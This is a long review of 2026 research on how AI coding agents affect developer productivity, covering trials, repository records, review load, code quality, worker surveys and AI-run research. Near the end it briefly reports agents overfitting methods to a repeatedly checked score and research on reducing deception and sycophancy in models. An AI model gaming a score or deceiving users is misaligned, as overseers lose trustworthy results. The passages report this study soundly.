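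A Carnegie Mellon study also compared two AI tools, having 20 experienced Copilot users work with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, according to the newsletter article *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* Neither study can show how much faster people work with an agent than without AI. Thomas searched for randomized evidence in August 2026 and found only four trials with an AI-free group: Cui and colleagues' trial at three companies, Google's, *Dear Diary* and METR's first.

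Agents can still do badly in specialized work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of tests at a company. On the first day, developers completed three of 12 tasks with an agent and nine of 12 without AI. On the second, they completed one of nine with an agent and five of nine without AI. With so few people, an unlucky assignment of tasks could explain some of the gap. The only task completed with an agent on the second day was done by the developer with the most AI experience, while the most experienced robotics engineer completed none. By then, the developers' complaints had shifted from the agent's errors to the difficulty of explaining the task to it.

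## Records of work from teams using AI tools

Companies and code-hosting sites log developers' work automatically, so researchers can study it without asking anyone to give up AI. The logs show who made each commit, when each pull request opened and merged, how many lines it changed and who reviewed it. They cover thousands of people at their ordinary jobs, including heavy AI users of the kind who may have avoided METR's second experiment. But developers usually choose when to adopt a tool, so adopters may differ from everyone else. And although the logs measure output, they contain little about how many hours of work a pull request took or whether anyone needed it.

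### Comparing changes instead of levels

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that early adopters of AI at one company were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues before they started using it. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would therefore count this earlier difference as an effect of AI. Comparing adopters only with their own past output would count the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. The better studies combine both comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among similar non-adopters from the change among adopters.

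Suppose developers who adopt an AI agent go from 10 pull requests a month to 15, a 50% increase, while the control group goes from 8 to 10, a 25% increase. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, so the estimated effect is 20%. This estimate is correct only if both groups' output would have grown by the same percentage without AI. Researchers can check that the groups grew at similar rates before adoption, but they cannot rule out that developers install an agent just as a busy project begins.

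*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this bias by applying its method to two products that are not AI tools. Commits rose 137% in the first week after developers took out a paid GitHub subscription, but the rise soon disappeared. Commits rose 413% in the first week after developers started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, and settled at 23% above the earlier level. Early spikes in activity are therefore poor evidence that a tool works. Some of the 23% may be a real benefit of Docker, so it is a rough upper limit on the lasting bias.

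### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5. As controls, they sampled engineers who never used the tools and divided them into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to how those groups' daily output had tracked the adopters' over the previous 15 months, then used it to predict what the adopters would have merged without the agents.

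Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers ran the model as if the rollout had happened the previous October, it estimated a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero. This makes it less likely that the adopters would have pulled ahead without the rollout.

These engineers already had Copilot, including an agent, in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents, not the full effect of AI. It also comes from people keen enough to start in the first week, who may benefit more than later adopters.

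The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier study of open-source projects using the AI editor Cursor found that the gains had disappeared by the third month, so the Microsoft result is some evidence that newer agents have a more lasting effect.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Compared with weeks when they did not use an agent, engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five days or more. The researchers treat these figures as associations, because engineers may have had lighter tasks in the weeks when they used the tools most. By the same method, the increase was 25% for Copilot CLI users and 11% for Claude Code users. The researchers suggest that engineers used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot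 CLI fitted Microsoft's way of working better. They work for Microsoft and acknowledge that this may have shaped their study.

### One company's attempt to double its output

He et al. studied 28 months of records covering 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The number of pull requests opened by the average active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

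AI probably accounts for only part of this. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer first adopted a tool, and the rest built up with use. Because busy developers also accumulate more AI-written code, some of that later gain may reflect how productive they already were. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not adopted yet, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

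Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Neither check shows that the extra code was useful. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7.

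### Agents in open-source projects

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, asked what agents add for projects that already use AI editors. They dated each project's adoption of agents to the month of its first agent-written pull request, usually in spring or summer 2025, and matched the project with others that had been growing in similar ways.

| Change after adopting agents | 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI editors | 117 projects with AI editors |
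|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

AI editors may have already delivered most of the benefit. The projects with editors were also more popular and received more pull requests, so their maintainers may have had less capacity to absorb extra code. Given its standard error, the 3% estimate is consistent with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. At Microsoft, agents raised output among people who already had AI editors, which suggests that the 2025 result may not hold for the stronger models of 2026.

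These projects were also unusually heavy users of coding agents, since Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten agent-written pull requests. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) studied 2,361 popular projects and found that the median project had only one or two such pull requests between May and July 2025.

Agents may also change which work developers attempt. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 GitHub users and identified the programming language of each of the 57 million files those users changed. In the month a developer first used Claude Code, the number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About 1.2 of these were languages they had not used earlier in the data. Specialists who knew few languages started two to three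 times as many new ones as equally active generalists.

When Quispe and Xu excluded every commit that credited Claude as a co-author, about two-thirds of the rise in active programming languages remained, so the result isn't just a count of the agent's own work. They do not claim that Claude Code caused the whole change. Someone who has decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language such as Rust may install an agent for that reason. The finding fits the randomized trials, where AI helped most with unfamiliar code, and it shows a benefit that a trial with fixed tasks would miss.

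### Codex engineers' 24-hour days

Epoch AI tried to convert output into working time. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make exactly that change without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate, spread the hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change, and totaled each contributor's hours per day.

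| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Judged to need at least 12 hours | Judged to need at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Summer 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Autumn 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Winter 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Spring 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first figure of 2.0% covers only two days, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 is better evidence of a trend. The AI judges largely agreed on which changes were bigger but not on how long they would take. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the judges' estimates were double the true values, a "24-hour" day would represent 12 hours of unaided work.

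Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on time saved. Suppose an engineer uses Codex to build a testing tool in a day, and the same tool would take 30 hours by hand. Without AI, the engineer might have built a simple version in four hours, or none at all. AI then saved at most four hours of work the engineer would otherwise have done, and the rest is extra output of unknown value. The 8% also describes exceptional days, as three-quarters of contributor-days in spring 2026 still fell below 12 hours.

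### The load on reviewers

At the company with the doubling target, the monthly number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. He and colleagues found that the company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

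AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size that month, but they did not need more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger collection of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

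*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) points out that delays grow quickly as reviewers approach their capacity. Suppose a team can review ten pull requests a day on average and receives eight. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If AI increases pull requests by 19%, to 9.5 a day, the average time quadruples to 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days.

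Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, reports a much larger slowdown than He and colleagues do. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes Faros's data on 22,000 developers, in which median review time rose 441.5% and merges without any review rose 31.3%. Faros compared each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use. It had no control group, so its figures include the effects of everything else that changed between those periods. The independent records support the direction of the change, but not a fivefold increase in review time.

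Open-source projects often merge agents' work without a recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests have none. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) looked at agent-written changes to both a program and the files that control how it is deployed. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of these changes got no outside review, and half of those merged in under about 31 minutes. The developer directing the agent may have checked the code before opening the pull request, but the lack of a recorded review means that a second person probably did not check it.

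AI reviewers respond within minutes, but maintainers who adopt one may also receive more pull requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after maintainers adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, pull requests from humans rose for a month and then fell, eventually below the control group's level, while those from bots kept rising.

People outside a team can also add to its work by using AI. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, closed a programme that had paid for reports of curl's security flaws for six years, because worthless AI-written reports were taking up maintainers' time. *Vibe Coding* notes that he also praised AI for finding deep flaws when skilled people used it.

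### Defects and upkeep

The evidence that agents make code harder to maintain is stronger than the evidence that they make it fail. Agarwal and colleagues found that complexity rose both in projects that already used AI editors and in projects that did not, even where output hardly changed. But in the projects that already used AI editors, complexity was rising two months before agents arrived, so agents may not explain all of the increase. The increase in warnings was clear only in the projects that had not been using AI editors.

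He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These checks would detect a sudden fall in quality, but not code that becomes hard to change a year later. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which 22.7% of the problems that agents introduced and automatic checks detected were still in the latest version of the code.

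*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five AI agents and found that on several measures of quality and later maintenance, they differed more from one another than from human developers. A single defect rate for AI-written code would hide these differences between agents.

### From more code to more software

Demirer and colleagues tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from first lines of code to release. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have used it privately. The table shows changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The agents in it are the kind that a developer supervises as they run.

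| Measure of output | Autocomplete, 2022 | Supervised agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The gains shrink at nearly every step towards finished software. Wordier code probably inflates the figure in the first row, but it cannot explain why releases rose so much less than pull requests. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing changes and managing releases.

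These figures average each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total output has risen only 11%. The most active quarter of developers increased their commits by 62%, compared with the average of 109%. The estimate for releases covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, and some of the later code may not have been released by the time the study ended.

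More finished software has reached the public, but people do not seem to be using more of it. Before mid-2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month; in April 2026, about 100,000 did. Each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may lack the time to find them. App stores also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

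Evidence from inside companies conflicts on whether software becomes less reliable when teams adopt AI. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, associated AI adoption with more frequent delivery but less stable software. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* cites a non-randomised study in which the average time from commit to deployment fell 39% and the share of changes that caused failures fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. Neither study can separate the effects of AI from those of other improvements a company makes at the same time. Overall, faster coding has probably increased delivery somewhat, but by much less than it has increased the amount of code written.

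### Agreement with the randomized experiments

Microsoft's 24% increase in pull requests would mean engineers spent 19% less time on each one if their hours and the size of changes stayed the same. METR's follow-up estimated that developers returning from its first trial took 18% less time, but new ones took only 4% less. The 19% and 18% figures are close partly by luck, since METR distrusts its own estimates and Microsoft's engineers had AI both before and after the rollout.

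Autocomplete allows a closer comparison, because Demirer and colleagues studied the same product at about the same time as the randomized trial at three companies. The trial found increases of 26% in pull requests and 14% in commits, while Demirer and colleagues estimate 11% and 36%. They regard the results as consistent, but the larger increase was in pull requests in the trial and in commits in their study, which is a reason not to rely on any single count.

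The records also bear on the slowdown METR found in 2025. *Vibe Coding* conjectured in August 2026 that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, but noted that no study it had reviewed was designed to test this. A study by He and colleagues partly tests it. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the true effect in the older ones could be zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Still, the weak result in older repositories fits METR's finding that early-2025 tools did not speed up experts on long-established projects.

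Pull-request counts can also rise without any task getting faster, because a developer who runs two agents at once may merge twice as many changes. METR timed individual tasks in its trials and had trouble accounting for this way of working, so larger gains in the 2026 records do not contradict the trial results.

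## What workers report, and why speed differs from value

Task times and pull-request counts don't measure how valuable the finished work was. Researchers can ask workers about that directly in surveys, which can also reach people whom trials struggle to recruit, such as developers who refuse to work without AI. But workers can be badly wrong about how AI affects them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

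### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed companies or teams. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months.

The survey asked about uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity, in two senses. One question concerned speed, meaning how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. Three others concerned value, which METR defined as whatever the respondent, their team or its leadership would find valuable:

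- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

Someone whose work AI had made twice as valuable should answer two months, two copies and one half.

The median speed-up was 3 times, while the median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

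METR designed the months and fraction questions to give matching answers, but the answers did not match. It had also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because splitting one person's job among several people creates extra work, but the answers were not clearly higher. Respondents evidently found value hard to quantify.

### Checks on the answers

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, though the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. People with unusual views on AI may be more willing to finish a long survey about it. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some who were less interested in AI.

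METR gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as a threefold difference between their "months" and "copies" answers, or working hours that added up to at least 150% of their time. It removed ten of the original 359 respondents for scoring more than five points. About a third of respondents had no suspicious answers. Changing the cut-off made little difference to most results, although the median for speed was less stable. These checks catch careless answers, but not consistent overestimates of AI's benefit.

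METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who put their value uplift at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two others gave accounts that didn't fit what METR believed agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

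A question about money gave a rough check on the more typical answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests they value the tools highly, but the evidence is weak because METR had Claude estimate the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees may also offer less than the tools are worth because their employers get most of the benefit.

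### Old tasks, new tasks and value

One reason speed and value differ is that people change what they do when AI makes some tasks cheaper. METR separates old tasks, which a worker would do on a typical day without AI, from new tasks, which the same worker chooses once AI is available. Some new tasks may not involve AI at all. Under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

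Suppose AI cuts a worker's core work from eight hours to six. The worker uses the spare two hours to build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours without AI, so nobody would have built it. The dashboard is worth as much as three hours of the old core work.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value, in hours of old core work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Dashboard | 20 | 2 | 3 |
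| Both | 28 | 8 | 11 |

The uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33, and the uplift on new tasks is 28/8, or 3.5. In an eight-hour day, the worker produces 11 hours' worth of value instead of eight, so the value uplift is 11/8, or about 1.38. If asked how long today's tasks would have taken without AI, the worker could truthfully answer 3.5 times as long, even though their employer gained 38% more value.

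The worker didn't build the dashboard when it took 20 hours, so it must be worth less than 20 hours of core work at the old speed. They did build it when it took two hours, so it must be worth at least the core work they could have done in that time. That work would have taken 2 hours 40 minutes at the old speed, assuming more core work of the same value was available. The value uplift is therefore between 1.33, the uplift on the old tasks, and 3.5, the uplift on the new tasks.

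Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general version. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the hours that one unit of each task takes without and with AI, and let x⁰ and x¹ be the amounts of each task that the worker chooses in the two cases. Then, adding up over all tasks,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

The argument for the lower bound is that a worker with AI could keep the same mix of tasks and do more of it. If AI lets them do 1.33 times as much of everything in a day, they can produce 1.33 times the value, and they will change the mix only if they can do better still. For the upper bound, a worker without AI could have done a smaller amount of the new mix. If the new tasks would have taken 3.5 days without AI, they could have done 1/3.5 of them in a day. They preferred the old tasks, so the new tasks are worth at most 3.5 times as much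 as the old ones.

The gap between the bounds grows when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, and AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests. The uplift is 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, the value uplift is 41%. When AI instead cuts each pull request from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 200% on new ones and 124% in value.

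METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, explains the name by comparing AI's effect to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, rather than making every car cheaper. A buyer who would have bought the Toyota gains something, but much less than the full price cut.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common with AI. One of them started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. The apps would have taken months by hand and took minutes with Claude. But he had written hardly any personal software before, which suggests that it was worth little to him compared with the time needed to write it by hand. In a case like this, the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

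### Where the order can fail

Both bounds depend on workers using their time well. If the dashboard were worth only one hour of core work and the worker built it for fun, the value uplift would be 9/8, or about 1.13, which is below the uplift on old tasks. METR acknowledges that people allocate their time according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may also spend time on AI now to learn skills they will need later, and employers find it hard to reward people for choosing the most valuable work. Any of these can make the inequality false, and METR notes that the uplift on new tasks could even fall below the uplift on old ones.

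The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value, which will often be untrue. A team that already has all the reports it can read gains little from twice as many, so the hours AI saves on reports are worth less than the old-task uplift implies, unless people can use those hours for something else useful.

Dividing work into tasks is partly arbitrary. METR illustrates the problem with a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for occupational tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about five times faster. They multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 to get their estimate. But the fivefold figure comes from requests people chose to send to Claude. Translating a single paragraph into French with Claude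 may take a fifth of the time, while much of a professional translator's work speeds up far less. METR therefore thinks 17% is probably too high.

Estimates also depend on whether researchers measure how people divide their time before or after they start using AI. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times as fast, and people shift time towards them. In Cunningham's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 (meaning that more of one task readily makes up for less of another), output rises 40% if the faster tasks took up 10% of working time before AI. If they take up 10% afterwards, output rises only 8.7%, because that implies they took up only about 2% before. Records of AI use show the later share, so treating it as the earlier one would greatly overstate the gain in this case.

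### The time savings in seven people's transcripts

A METR researcher tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven METR technical staff ran with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. The study measured each person's time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if they were directing several sessions. GPT-5 then read condensed transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output by hand. Its instructions were to give no credit for failed work, abandoned work or setting up agents.

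Dividing the second time by the first gave savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on assisted tasks, after the researcher allowed for day-to-day variation. The table gives the central estimate for each person. The last column extends it to an eight-hour day, assuming AI had no effect on the person's other work.

| Staff member | Time-saving factor on assisted tasks | Hours a day using Claude Code | Average number of main agents running | Factor over an eight-hour day |
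|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The median falls from 3.9 on assisted tasks to 1.9 over the whole day. A's figure doesn't change, because A already worked more than eight hours with the agent. This drop is one of three reasons the study treats the time savings as a soft upper bound on productivity gains.

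People also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of their own work and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those pieces made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. For example, a time-saving factor of 5 for that person would fall to about 2.7 if the extra work had no value, so the true figure would be between 2.7 and 5. The largest saving in A's transcripts, 196 times, came from asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a job that would take 13 hours by hand according to GPT-5's estimate. Without AI, A might have compared three tools and picked one.

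The other reason is that GPT-5 probably overestimated how long the work would take by hand. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by staff, but tended to be too high. It often treated a session as successful when the user had just left, and it missed cases where someone undid the work in a later session. Several staff also estimated their own time saved for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the figure calculated from their transcripts.

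The bound is soft because some errors could be in the opposite direction. A person might gain even more from AI on work outside Claude Code, although the author doubted this was true of these seven.

The transcripts also show why timing one task at a time may miss part of AI's benefit. Staff member A often had ten or more terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans that let agents run for one to three hours or more while A started others. Time savings were higher on days when people ran more agents at once. But some of the additional tasks may have been worth little, so this is better evidence of higher output than of higher value.

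### How far to trust self-reports

Reported time savings can fall sharply even while the tools improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved over that year, so most of the real savings probably did not disappear. Developers may have become more realistic or begun comparing their work with the previous year's AI-assisted work, or the survey may have reached different people. In each case, one year's answers are a poor guide to how much time AI saves.

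Engineers' satisfaction with a tool doesn't reliably show how much time it saves them. In a survey of 2,898 engineers, *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although it saved them only 30 minutes a week, while over 100 who saved more than two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

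Wittig and Mailach warn that positively worded survey questions can also make harm look like a neutral result. If a survey asks developers whether they agree that AI makes them faster, a developer whom AI slows down can only disagree, as would one whose speed didn't change.

Comparing workers' reports with records of their work usually gives reason to be cautious about the reports. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) reports that staff at NAV IT, part of Norway's public sector, felt more productive with AI, but activity in 703 code repositories did not increase significantly over two years. Staff could still have been right if AI improved their work without adding commits or lines of code. Across the studies in *Vibe Coding*, the largest gains came from reports by workers and vendors and the smallest from independent measurements, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. But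 those studies covered different tools and tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how far workers exaggerate.

The 2025 trial is still the only study METR knows of that directly tested developers' estimates against measured times for the same work. Developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to METR's 2026 survey made the same error, the median speed-up would be 2 times instead of 3, and the value uplift would be between about 0.9 and 1.3. One trial of 16 people is too little evidence to justify this correction, but it shows that the survey is compatible with a fairly small gain in value.

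METR considers the survey's averages plausible but suspects respondents might give lower answers if they thought for longer. It recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the value of their colleagues' work more accurately than those colleagues do. METR (2026) has also criticised the sample size and framing of Anthropic's survey of its own staff.

Self-reports are still useful for learning what people do differently because of AI. A worker can say that they would never have built a dashboard by hand, which no commit log records. METR had to ask developers in its follow-up trial to learn that they were withholding tasks. Workers' answers to factual questions are easier to believe than their estimates of how much more valuable AI made a month of their work.

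### Large claims and small measured effects

A developer who reports a threefold speed-up may be describing the new mix of tasks, while a trial measures a mix closer to the old one. METR thinks the tasks in its two trials fell between the old and new mixes. In the dashboard example, a 3.5-fold speed-up on today's tasks corresponds to a gain of about a third on the old ones, so a large self-reported speed-up and a modest trial result need not conflict.

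This explanation doesn't apply to the 2025 trial. Developers in that trial did not seem to change which tasks they did because of AI, so speed and value should have been close, yet they still misjudged their speed. The later survey suggests that both problems occur. METR was surprised that the reported value uplift was not further below the speed-up. It had expected academics, for example, to spend time on websites that AI made very quick to build but that added little to their research. Some respondents may have been thinking of speed even when asked about value.

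Value that reaches one worker may also not show up in a company's results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, although 69% of firms were using it. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers feel 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. But developers are a minority of staff at most firms, so a large gain in a software team could be too small to notice in a company-wide figure even if all the extra work were valuable.

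METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of changing tasks by giving all participants the same one. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the result measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not from AI over none. The task also had a single measurable goal, like a problem in a heuristic programming contest, so the experiment left out the work of deciding what was worth doing.

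## Evidence from AI research inside the companies

METR's fixed research task had a clear goal and a single score, but much of the work at an AI company has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies the work of the company's coding agents using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. The last column below is a rough guide to how far a program could score the work in each phase, as an automated judge scores a contest entry.

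| Phase | Work it covers | Could a program score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | rarely, since a choice may take months to prove right or wrong |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications | sometimes, by running the experiment |
| Build | code and datasets | often, as far as whether the code works |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | often, by speed, cost and crashes |
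| Analyze | experiments, models, deployments, outside research | sometimes, if a further test can confirm the explanation |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | rarely |

Most of the evidence concerns building and running experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and do less to test how well a system comes up with research ideas or chooses between them.

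### Research tasks with a fixed score

Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

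This is close to a heuristic programming contest, since the model can time each version and try again. The company warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers comparisons between models, and between models and a person, more informative.

Public competitions on similar tasks show why the starting code matters. In the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* cites an estimate that the training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. Entrants have credited AI with five of the improvements, which make up a fairly small share of the total. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds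 by about 23%. METR does not consider the recent AI contributions to either competition outstanding by historical standards.

So a model that makes neglected code run 52 times as fast may only slightly speed up code that experts have been improving for years. The code for a company's largest training runs is probably more like the second kind, since even a small speedup there saves a lot of money.

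Anthropic also tried a more open-ended problem, published in April 2026. It asked a team of Claude agents to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question that matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the fraction of a gap that the agents closed:

gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

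The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score (the floor) and the strong model's score after training on correct answers (the ceiling). Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, those results would be scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They also had more time than the humans, working 800 hours in total compared with about 80 for two people working full-time for a week. But their computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which is well below what an AI researcher earns.

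The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that agents that can check their score repeatedly tend to find methods that suit one experimental setup. Contest organisers guard against this by ranking entrants on new inputs, but a research team has to find out for itself whether a method works in other setups.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Success on ten problems is much less likely to be a fluke than success on one. But the agents started with failures that were already well characterized, as the title indicates,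 and identifying a problem and working out how to measure it can be much of the research.

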